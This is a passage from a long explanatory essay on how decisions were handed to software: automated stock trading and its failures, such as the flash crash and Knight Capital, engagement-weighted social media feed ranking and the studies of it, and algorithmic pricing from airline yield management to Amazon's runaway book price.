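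Exchanges next switched to pricing stocks in cents, which Congress and the SEC wanted in order to reduce the cost of trading. The switch was complete by April 2001. David Whitcomb, the finance professor who co-founded ATD, had campaigned for it and expected spreads to settle at around 2.5 or 3 cents, but for most heavily traded stocks they fell almost immediately to one cent. A market maker who had earned $250 by buying and reselling 1,000 shares at a 25-cent spread now earned $10, before costs. MacKenzie judges that this made market-making by people uneconomic, though no rule required them to stop. ATD suffered as well, because it depended on the same spreads and newer rivals had faster systems.

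### Why a quote had to be automatic

By 2004, the remaining manual market and the electronic ones worked poorly together. A specialist might show the best price for a stock while an electronic venue showed a price a cent worse but available immediately. The rules of the links between exchanges generally gave a market up to 30 seconds to respond to another market's order, and the price could easily change in that time. In its proposal that year, the SEC said it wanted to uphold the priority of the best price while addressing this difference between automated and manual quotes.

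Its answer was Regulation NMS (2005), short for "national market system". With some exceptions, the regulation's order protection rule bars trading venues from executing a trade at a price worse than the best quote on another exchange. The rule protects only automated quotes. For a quote to qualify, the exchange must execute an incoming order against it immediately, cancel whatever it cannot fill, and report back, all automatically. Representatives of the exchanges had told the SEC in 2004 that an automatic response meant one "without any manual intervention".

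Suppose a specialist offers shares at $20.00 and an electronic venue offers them at $20.01. The electronic venue may ignore the specialist's lower price and sell at $20.01 if he must approve each trade, but not if his exchange fills orders automatically. The SEC still allowed human judgment on the floor, but an exchange that relied on it would lose the rule's protection for its prices.

The NYSE had already been working on a hybrid market, which combined a trading floor with automatic execution, and it adopted one over the next two years. According to the SEC's 2010 review of the stock market, the exchange took 10.1 seconds on average to execute a small order in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Its share of trading in the stocks it listed fell from 79% to 25% over the same period. The specialists' successors still work on the floor, but they quote mostly by algorithm.

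The 2005 rule comes closest in this history to an explicit decision to delegate, because the SEC put in writing that a quote would lose its protection if a person had to approve the trade. But the SEC was deciding how to protect prices, and it did not discuss whether machines should take over the market maker's work. Traflet and Gruver find that its decisions over several decades reflected a consistent belief that markets would be fairer with more competing venues, more technology and less powerful specialists. The agency largely got all three, but it did not foresee that high-frequency trading would come with them.

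In *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), its proposal to repeal the order protection rule, the SEC says that Regulation NMS pushed US markets towards automation, but accepts that they might have automated without it. Britain's experience suggests they would have, because trading in London became extremely fast although Britain never had a rule of this kind.

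### Races lasting millionths of a second

The best measurements of that speed come from London. Ordinary market data show only successful trades, so researchers can see who won a race to trade on an outdated quote but not who lost, and cannot be sure there was a race at all. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the messages between trading firms and the stock exchange's computers, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Its sample covers all the stocks in the FTSE 350 index on 43 trading days in autumn 2015, and contains 2.2 billion messages according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

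One study found about one race per minute between trading firms in each of the 100 largest stocks. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person needs about 200 milliseconds to press a button after seeing a light come on, which is enough time for 20,000 to 40,000 such races in a row. A signal in a glass fiber travels about two kilometers in 10 microseconds, so trading firms pay to keep their computers in the same building as the exchange's.

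These races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and Chicago Booth's *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading* reports that six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest price step, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Market makers who expect to lose some of these races quote wider spreads to cover the losses, which costs other investors about half a basis point (0.005%), or 50p on a £10,000 trade.

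That is small compared with what investors have gained. On a $50 share, a 25-cent spread is 50 basis points and a one-cent spread is 2. Algorithms don't account for all of that fall, because smaller price steps and competition between venues produced part of it. But Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld isolated some of the algorithms' effect in a 2011 article in the *Journal of Finance*. In 2003, the NYSE began publishing its best quotes automatically, a few groups of stocks at a time, instead of relying on specialists to publish them by hand. Algorithmic trading increased as each group switched, and spreads narrowed among large stocks. They found no clear benefit for small stocks.

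Automation has almost certainly benefited people who buy a few hundred shares of a large company. The benefit is less clear for a pension fund selling a million shares, because the fund has to split the sale into many small orders, and fast traders may detect the pattern and move the price before the fund finishes.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff at the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

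Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 stock index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. Its staff chose a program that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how fast it sold. The sale took 20 minutes, while the company's earlier sale of similar size, made partly by hand and with attention to price, had taken more than five hours.

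High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts, then sold them on, largely to each other. This raised trading volume, and the fund's program sold faster because it set its pace by volume. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than at the start. At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange's software detected that further orders could send the price sharply lower and paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back when trading resumed, and the futures price began to rise.

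By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to pause after unusually large price moves so that staff could check the data and the firm's losses. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many paused together, few serious bids remained. Some sell orders were matched with "stub quotes", bids as low as a cent that market makers had posted only to meet a formal duty to quote. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, with some shares trading at a cent and others at $100,000. Most prices had returned to reasonable levels by 3:00.

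People reversed some of the results only after the event, when the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices more than 60% away from the earlier price. The cut-off was crude, and an investor who had sold at 55% below the earlier price still bore the loss.

The NYSE tried to bring people in as prices fell. When a stock moved too far too fast, the exchange suspended automatic execution so that traders on the floor could look for a sensible price. But the order protection rule did not cover quotes in this slow state, so other exchanges could ignore them and keep trading the same stocks at lower prices.

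The cause of the crash remains disputed. The Chicago exchange objected that the fund's sales were a small part of total volume. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with pushing the futures price down, including on the day of the crash, by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though his orders probably could not have caused the crash alone.

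### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In the 2000s, while ATD was racing to make its systems faster, a young programmer accidentally swapped a plus sign and a minus sign in the code that dealt with the shares the firm held. In the formula above, this turns c = v − kq into c = v + kq, so the more shares the program owns, the more it will pay for the next ones. ATD's program repeatedly doubled its position. The trader noticed and pressed the stop button after 52 seconds, by which time the firm had lost $3 million. Its systems once had risk controls that would have caught the error, but Whitcomb told MacKenzie that staff had removed them to save time.

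Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, made a much more expensive mistake on 1 August 2012, which the SEC detailed in its 2013 order against the firm. Knight had written new code for the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, in preparation for a new NYSE program for small investors' orders. The code reused a software flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg.

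In late July, a technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. No one checked the work. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg kept sending orders to the exchanges because it no longer tracked whether earlier ones had been filled. Staff could see that something was badly wrong but not what. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued it within days, and Getco,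 a high-frequency trading firm, took it over the following year.

Speed explains the size of the loss, but Knight's staff had 45 minutes to stop the system, which should have been ample. ATD's trader needed less than a minute because he had a button that stopped everything. Knight had no agreed procedure for shutting the system down, and its staff tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading. The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it.

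### Limits set beforehand

After the flash crash, US regulators and exchanges introduced several automatic limits on trading. From June 2010, exchanges halted trading in a large stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013, they began to replace this rule with price bands. For most large stocks, the band runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $50, nobody can trade the stock below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the stock stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, its main exchange halts trading in it for five minutes. A 7% or 13% drop in the S&P 500 index stops the entire stock market for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a 20% drop closes the market until the next morning. These market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020.

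The exchanges also banned stub quotes. The SEC's market access rule, which took effect for brokers in July 2011, requires them to use automatic checks to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like errors. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it, in the first case it brought under the rule.

People choose all these numbers, and a five-minute halt gives them time to look at the news, phone each other and enter new orders. But software decides when to halt a stock, because nobody could do it quickly enough. The halts can also cause problems. On the morning of 24 August 2015, turbulent trading set off nearly 1,300 halts in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. Traders could not get the prices of halted securities, which they needed to value others, and some funds fell far below the value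 of their holdings.

### Slowing the machines down

IEX, a trading venue that became an exchange in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, mainly by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fiber. The delay gives the exchange time to update certain orders in its book when prices change elsewhere, before a faster trader can trade against them at the old price. Under the SEC's 2005 interpretation, an automated quote had to respond with no programmed delay, and National Law Review explained that any other quote counted as manual. The SEC changed its interpretation in June 2016 to allow delays too short to hinder access to a quote. IEX's delay is at least 35 times as long as a typical race between traders in London, but a person's reaction time is almost 600 times as long as the delay, so it protects some investors from the fastest machines but is too short to let a human trader take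 part.

Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim have proposed a larger change called frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price instead of handling them one at a time. Suppose bad news makes a market maker's bid of $19.99 two cents too high. Today, the first firm to sell to the market maker gains two cents a share. In a batch auction, the market maker has until the end of the interval to cancel its bid. If it doesn't, the firms that want to sell to it must compete on price, which drives the price down towards $19.97, so being a microsecond faster gives a firm very little advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that designs which eliminate these races would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

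The proposal makes economic sense, but exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, and traders are reluctant to move to a new venue until others have done so. Taiwan's stock exchange had long matched orders in batches, most recently every five seconds, which is long enough for a person to react, but it switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

### Repealing the rule that favored automatic quotes

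The SEC held public discussions of the order protection rule in September and December 2025 and proposed abolishing it on 11 June 2026. The vote was unanimous, though Gillison (2026) notes in *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap 'order protection rule'* that only three of the five seats were filled, all by Republicans. The chairman, Paul Atkins, had voted against the rule as a commissioner in 2005.

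The SEC now blames the rule for some of the speed race. Because traders must take account of the best automated quote on every exchange, they effectively have to connect to all of them, directly or through another firm. New exchanges can therefore count on traders connecting to them, and the number of exchanges trading US stocks has grown to 17. With orders spread across so many exchanges, prices briefly differ between them, and the fastest firms profit from the differences. The agency also believes the rule has failed to draw trading onto public exchanges. Off-exchange trading in NYSE-listed stocks rose from 13% of volume in February 2005 to 47% in January 2026.

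The objections are mostly about price. Gayed's investment newsletter article *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) lists the trading firm Citadel Securities, the campaign group Better Markets and five senators among the opponents, some of whom warn that small investors could pay more. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, wants fewer venues and less complexity, but Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* reports that it is asking the SEC to sort out the related rules first. The SEC replies that brokers would still have a legal duty to seek the best terms for their customers. It had received about 1,200 comments by October, and its head of trading, Jamie Selway, expected a decision in the first quarter of 2027.

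Repeal would not put specialists back in charge. The SEC argues that fast automatic links between markets, which were patchy in 2005, are now so widespread that the rule is unnecessary. Joe Mecane of Citadel Securities told the agency that abolishing the rule would not greatly reduce the cost of connecting to small exchanges, partly because firms are already connected to them and partly because the duty to seek the best terms makes it difficult to disconnect.

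## How social media feeds came to be ranked by predicted engagement

Social media feeds were too numerous for any staff of editors to arrange, much as share trades had become too fast for people to judge individually. A newspaper editor picks perhaps a dozen stories for a front page that every reader sees. By 2021 Facebook had nearly three billion users, each with a different feed that kept changing.

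Facebook and Twitter did not take this work away from editors, though. On Twitter before 2016, users chose which accounts to follow, and the site showed them whatever those accounts posted or passed on, newest first. Time order is also an algorithm, but one simple enough for any user to check. It favors people who post often, and it works badly when there are too many posts to read. Someone who followed 500 accounts might see six jokes from a former colleague and miss the news of a sister's engagement. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), cites Instagram's report that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

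### What a ranking system calculates

A ranking system first gathers candidates, the few hundred posts it might show a user at that moment. For each one, a model predicts the probability of every kind of reaction, such as a like or a comment, mostly from what this user and similar users did with similar posts. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by score. It then makes adjustments, for example to stop one talkative friend from filling the screen. The score is

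score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the probability of one kind of reaction and each w is the number of points the company gives it. The industry calls all these reactions engagement, and the term also covers passive behavior such as lingering on a post. Credit scorecards add up points in much the same way, but lenders get their weights from statistics on past borrowers. In a feed, statistics supply the probabilities and people usually set the weights.

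Take an invented user, Maria, and two posts. Her cousin has posted a photo of a puppy, and the model predicts a 3% chance that Maria will like it and a 0.1% chance that she will comment. A neighbor has posted a complaint about cyclists, with a 0.5% chance of a like and a 0.3% chance of a comment. If a like is worth 1 point and a comment 30, the scores are

puppy: 1 × 0.030 + 30 × 0.001 = 0.060

cyclists: 1 × 0.005 + 30 × 0.003 = 0.095

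and Maria sees the complaint first. If the company cuts a comment to 5 points, the puppy scores 0.035 and the complaint 0.020, so the order reverses. The tipping point is 12.5 points. Maria's tastes are the same in both cases, and so are the model's predictions about her.

The probabilities in the example are small because, according to Narayanan, users of most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. The models are often wrong about how a particular person will respond to a particular post, but they are good at finding what will appeal to many people.

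### Facebook's change of goal

Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006. According to a timeline by the software vendor Infegy, the feed's default order changed from chronological to popularity in October 2009. By 2010 Facebook was using a formula called EdgeRank, which prioritized each post by how close the user seemed to be to the person posting, the type of post, and its age. Engineers wrote the rule for closeness by hand and decided how much more a photo should count than plain text. Facebook soon replaced EdgeRank with machine learning, which could learn that one user liked photos and another preferred events.

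During 2017 Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less and less, and the company's staff never fully worked out why. In November the News Feed team adopted a new goal, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced it in January 2018 as a way to bring friends and family closer, and said he expected it to reduce the time people spent on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, used leaked internal documents to show that the company also wanted to reverse the decline because it feared that people might eventually leave.

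*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the same leak, gives the weights from an internal note of 21 December 2017. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment of about five different words counted as significant. Facebook could multiply the total by 0.5 if the two people were connected only through a group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report the same points for likes, reactions and comments, but not for event replies.

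Facebook's staff had little more than a month to set these numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also drew on experiments that tested whether people would post more if their posts were given extra likes or comments. The company tested the scale three times on some users before launch. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told CNN that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts. A comment therefore earned 30 points whether it was a congratulation or an insult.

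The emoji weight, which applied to anger as well as love, was slightly older. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* dates it to 2017. According to Nieman Lab (2021), choosing an emoji took one more step than a like, and Facebook treated that extra step as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression.

The change worked by Facebook's measures. Comments fell more slowly, and tests mostly showed more people using the site each day. But the company's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was making angry voices louder. In April 2019 two of its researchers reported that a Polish political party's social media team estimated the party's posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. Politicians have a reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks, but publishers complained of the same pressure, and Facebook's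 researchers had also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

Staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Facebook removed it for civic and health information in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

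Facebook was quicker to adjust its new metric, MSI, when the metric reduced usage. In April 2018, three months after the launch, staff found that MSI was reducing the number of Android users in India. By the end of September, they had identified 11 countries where the company used a mixture of MSI and recommended video instead.

Facebook also changed the weights. It cut the angry emoji to 1.5 points and then, in a revision planned for October 2020, to zero. Staff had also considered half a point, and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public. Narayanan notes that the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the comment weight high, which may have given publishers a new reason to provoke arguments. No later documents have come out that show whether it did. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on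 likely comments and shares for political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) links Facebook's later changes to a fall in how much news people saw.

### A new metric at YouTube and a new default at Twitter

Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and uploaders responded with clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualized. YouTube then switched to ranking by expected watch time. A video that most people abandon after ten seconds now gets little credit in the ranking, even if its thumbnail attracts clicks. The change fixed this fault without anyone at YouTube having to judge individual thumbnails.

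Twitter moved its feed from time order to ranking in about five weeks. In February 2016 it offered users a feed with selected tweets at the top. Fortune (2016) reported that this was optional, but that Twitter would soon turn it on for everyone and let people opt out. It did so in mid-March, according to *What Does Twitter's Algorithmic Feed Mean for Social Marketing?* (Morris, 2016). Transport for London, which had used Twitter to announce delays as they happened, cut back on minor alerts because followers might now see them out of order.

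That was an explicit decision to delegate. Twitter had the authority to make it, announced it, and said what the software would do and which users it would affect. It also let users opt out, but another Fortune (2016) article pointed out that a similar option had made little difference at Facebook, where many users had not turned off filtering because the setting was hard to find, and many more did not know that the company filtered their feeds.

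### How small tests add up

Companies usually test a change to a feed with an A/B test, in which they give the change to a random sample of users and compare them with everyone else. If the chosen metric rises and nothing else gets noticeably worse, the company adopts the change, and the next test starts from the new version. If 40 changes in a row each raise engagement by 0.5%, together they raise it by about 22%. By then the feed may look nothing like the original, though nobody has compared the two and chosen the later one.

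Twitter could have made that comparison, because it kept a random 1% of its users on time order from 2016 onwards. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) mentions one use the company made of this group, which was to improve the ranking. At Facebook, an employee at least asked "Is Ranking Good?" in a May 2018 presentation, which is among the leaked documents that Gizmodo published.

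Tests also limit what a company can learn about harm. Facebook found that sending people more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so a test lasting a few weeks would have missed the decline. Damage to an election is even harder to detect, because it affects the people in the comparison group too.

A metric can also lead a company to reject a change to its feed. Around the start of 2021, Facebook used surveys of its users to train a model to recognize posts that were "bad for the world". The first version pushed such posts down the feed, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook adopted a weaker version.

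Facebook's executives chose the MSI metric, approved its launch and rejected some of the proposed fixes. Their staff chose the weights, and documents show this, which is unusual for a private company. But software had already been ordering the feed for years, so the decision in January 2018 was about what the software should aim for, not whether it should order the feed. Nobody at the company chose to put a complaint about cyclists at the top of one woman's screen, or to make a Polish party nastier. People set a handful of numbers, which the software used to make billions of separate decisions.

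### Switching the ranking off, and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds and followed them for up to three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party (affective polarization) did not detectably change.

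Ranking may have little influence on what people think, or it may already have had its influence by the time anyone switches it off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They could do so on X, formerly Twitter, because it let users choose between a ranked feed and one in time order. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 active US users to spend seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the time-ordered one.

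Among the people who had been using time order, 25% of those who moved to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with time order. Those who moved were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Moving people from the ranked feed to time order changed none of these views. A small sample is unlikely to be the reason, since three times as many people took part in that side of the experiment.

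The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Users who tried the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and those who left it kept following the accounts they already had. At the end of the study, the time-ordered feeds of users who had tried ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. If this is right, users who turn off the ranking get posts in time order again but still see posts from the accounts they followed while it was on. The main doubt is that people who had chosen time order may differ from other users in ways the survey did not capture, and may respond differently to the same posts.

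Gauthier and colleagues, like Guess and colleagues, found no effect on affective polarization in either direction. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did find an effect in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that used a large language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes in their X feeds, and either moved those posts down or added more. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare a shift of this size to about three years of change in American attitudes, but given the margins of error, each effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 4 degrees.

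These results conflict less than they seem to. Putting a feed in time order changes the whole feed at once and still leaves many hostile posts in it, while the browser extension removed nine-tenths of the exposure to one kind of post. The evidence that hostile posts have an effect is therefore better than the evidence that ranking in general does.

### What the ranking promotes

Huszár and colleagues, several of whom worked at Twitter, also compared the content of ranked and time-ordered feeds. Their comparison group was the 1% of users who had never had ranking, nearly two million daily active accounts. They counted how many people saw tweets from 3,634 accounts of elected politicians in seven countries between April and August 2020. Amplification of 100% means that a group's tweets reached twice as large a share of users with ranking as without it. In Canada the figure was 43% for the Liberals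 and 167% for the Conservatives, and in Britain it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries, and there was no significant difference in Germany.

The pattern did not hold for individual politicians, whose party membership did not predict how much they gained. This can happen because politicians' audiences overlap to different degrees, so a party's combined audience can't be worked out from its members' separate figures. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

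In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined whether users want what the ranking promotes. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets from both the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users, then asked the users about each tweet without saying which feed it came from. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06, but liked the political ones less, by 0.18.

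Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, then, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by users' stated preferences, anger fell, but readers also saw fewer tweets from the other side. Most of the reduction in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side.

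Later audits of X found a stronger tilt and reached different conclusions about extreme parties. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) examined posts by 436 German politicians and found that the default feed showed more from the far-right AfD than from any other party. Huszár and colleagues had found that the AfD was amplified less than moderate German parties. Some of the difference may come from method, because counts of appearances in the feed also depend on how often a party posts and how many likes it attracts. The platform's owner and code had also changed between the studies. Only 20% of the posts in the default feed came from accounts the user followed.

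Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. A language model operated each account according to one of 14 invented personas, deciding which posts to like and whom to follow. The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than a chronological one, but left-leaning posts gained no significant advantage. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) explains a common objection to automated audits, which is that a ranking system mostly reflects what it has learned about users' preferences, so an audit that does not control for behavior cannot show that the system itself favors anything. Morosini and colleagues partly answer this objection by keeping each persona's behavior fixed, but that behavior is still a language model's idea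 of how a progressive or a conservative would act.

### The right to a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of every feed that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a user's personal data. Meta offered one on Facebook and Instagram, but it was hard to find, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever a user closed and reopened them. Users who wanted the other version had to select it again each time.

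The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over this shortly before a national election (Bits of Freedom, 2025). On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam court held that making people choose again every time wore them down and infringed their autonomy, and that the reset was a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). It gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent for users in the Netherlands or face a fine of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

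Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026), it made them in three, on 6 January 2026, six days after an extended deadline, though about 4% of users still had the old design in mid-March. Meta lost its appeal on 10 March (Reuters, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, 2026). By then, Fabbri writes, it was contesting only procedural points, such as whether the case had been urgent. The appeal judges doubled the maximum fine to €10 million, and Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. If it wins there, it may be able to bring back the design it uses in the rest of the EU.

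The speed of the redesign suggests that engineering was not the main obstacle. Nobody has published how many people use the option. The European Commission seems not to know either, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research on questions including how often users switch to a feed without profiling. The nearest figure is for X, where 24% of active US users told Gauthier and colleagues that they used time order. The share is probably lower on Facebook and Instagram, because X displayed the two feeds as neighboring tabs, and the people who chose time order there were more likely to have a college education and to use the site for news.

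### Ranking with a language model's design

In January 2026 X published the code for a new ranking system, whose central model adapts the design of Grok-1, a large language model. The code's documentation, xAI's *X algorithm*, states that engineers have removed every hand-designed feature. EdgeRank relied on engineers' opinions about photos and text, whereas the new system learns such things from data. In the last step, the model still predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and the system combines these probabilities using weights. xAI kept that step in its May update.

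Language models can also rank posts by their content, as in the browser extension built by Piccardi and colleagues. Moving hostile posts down had no measurable effect on how often participants used X, or on how much they liked and reshared. This gives hope that a company might do the same voluntarily. But a week-long trial with a few hundred people in each group would not detect a one or two percent drop in engagement, and at Facebook the prospect of a "material tradeoff" was enough to stop a fix.

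## How price recommendations became prices

What a seller can charge depends on what other sellers charge, whereas Facebook could reweight its feed on its own. A shopkeeper who set prices by hand knew what the stock had cost, what the shop down the road charged and which goods weren't selling. Changing a price meant writing new labels, so most prices stayed the same for weeks. Similarly, the manager of an apartment building looked at nearby rents and how many of her apartments were empty, then chose a rent.

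Landlords' staff often learned nearby rents by asking competitors. The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), which sets out the US government's case against a rent software company, describes weekly phone calls about rents and vacancies. Some staff kept the answers in shared online documents. Rents set by hand were therefore less independent of each other than one might assume.

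### How many cheap seats to sell

Airlines were the first large industry to hand much of this work to software. Until 1978 a federal board controlled US fares. Once airlines could set their own, American Airlines had to respond to People Express, which sold very cheap tickets. If American matched those fares on every seat, it would lose the full fares that business travelers paid when they booked late. In 1985 it offered similar discounts, but only to people who booked early and only on some seats. Software calculated how many seats to discount on each flight, a practice that became known as yield management.

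Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC had published the basic rule in 1972. An airline should hold back an nth seat for late bookers as long as

P(D ≥ n) × F > f

where F is the full fare, f is the discount fare and P(D ≥ n) is the probability that at least n people will want to pay full fare. If the fares are $300 and $120, the probability has to be above 40%. Suppose the airline sees a 41% chance of at least 24 full-fare passengers and a 39% chance of at least 25. It holds back 24 seats and offers the rest at $120.

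People at American still wrote the list of fares, but the software opened and closed the cheap seats, so the price a customer saw could change from one hour to the next. Barry Smith, John Leimkuhler and Ross Darrow, who worked on the system, estimated in the journal *Interfaces* in 1992 that it had earned American $1.4 billion over three years. People Express had nothing comparable, lost a lot of money in 1986 and sold itself to a competitor. Its founder blamed American's software, though People Express had also made an expensive acquisition the year before.

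American's managers chose yield management and spent years building it. Other airlines had less choice, because they had just seen what could happen to a company without it.

### Rules, estimates and trial and error

The simplest pricing software follows a rule based on competitors' prices and needs no information about customers. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that Amazon sellers could use such tools to stay, for example, $1 below their rivals.

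Some pricing software predicts how much a seller would sell at each price, then picks the most profitable price. Suppose a landlord has ten empty apartments, and the program predicts that she will rent all ten at $1,850 a month but only nine at $2,100. Ten at $1,850 bring in $18,500 and nine at $2,100 bring in $18,900, so the program recommends $2,100, which would leave one apartment empty. A manager whose bonus depends on full buildings would choose $1,850.

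A learning algorithm starts without a rule or a model of demand, tries different prices, records the profit from each, and gradually settles on those that have earned the most.

### A $23 million book about flies

Two pricing programs of the simplest kind interacted on Amazon in 2011. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen recounts how a colleague tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91.

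Eisen watched the page for days and worked out the pattern. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. One round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is an increase of almost 27% a day. At that rate a price doubles in three days. Bordeebook's copy stood at $3,536,675.57 when Eisen first saw the pattern, and eight more rounds took it to $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. Starting from those two prices, the same rules would have passed $23 million again in 51 days.

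Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the only other new copy. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed a margin of 27%. Neither seller chose a price in the millions, or even a rising price. Prices rose because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, and each seller controlled only one of them. An upper limit in either program would have stopped the climb.

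Nobody seems to have paid $23 million for the book. The price was so absurd that people noticed it, but a price that is 5% too high doesn't stand out.

### Where a rent recommendation came from

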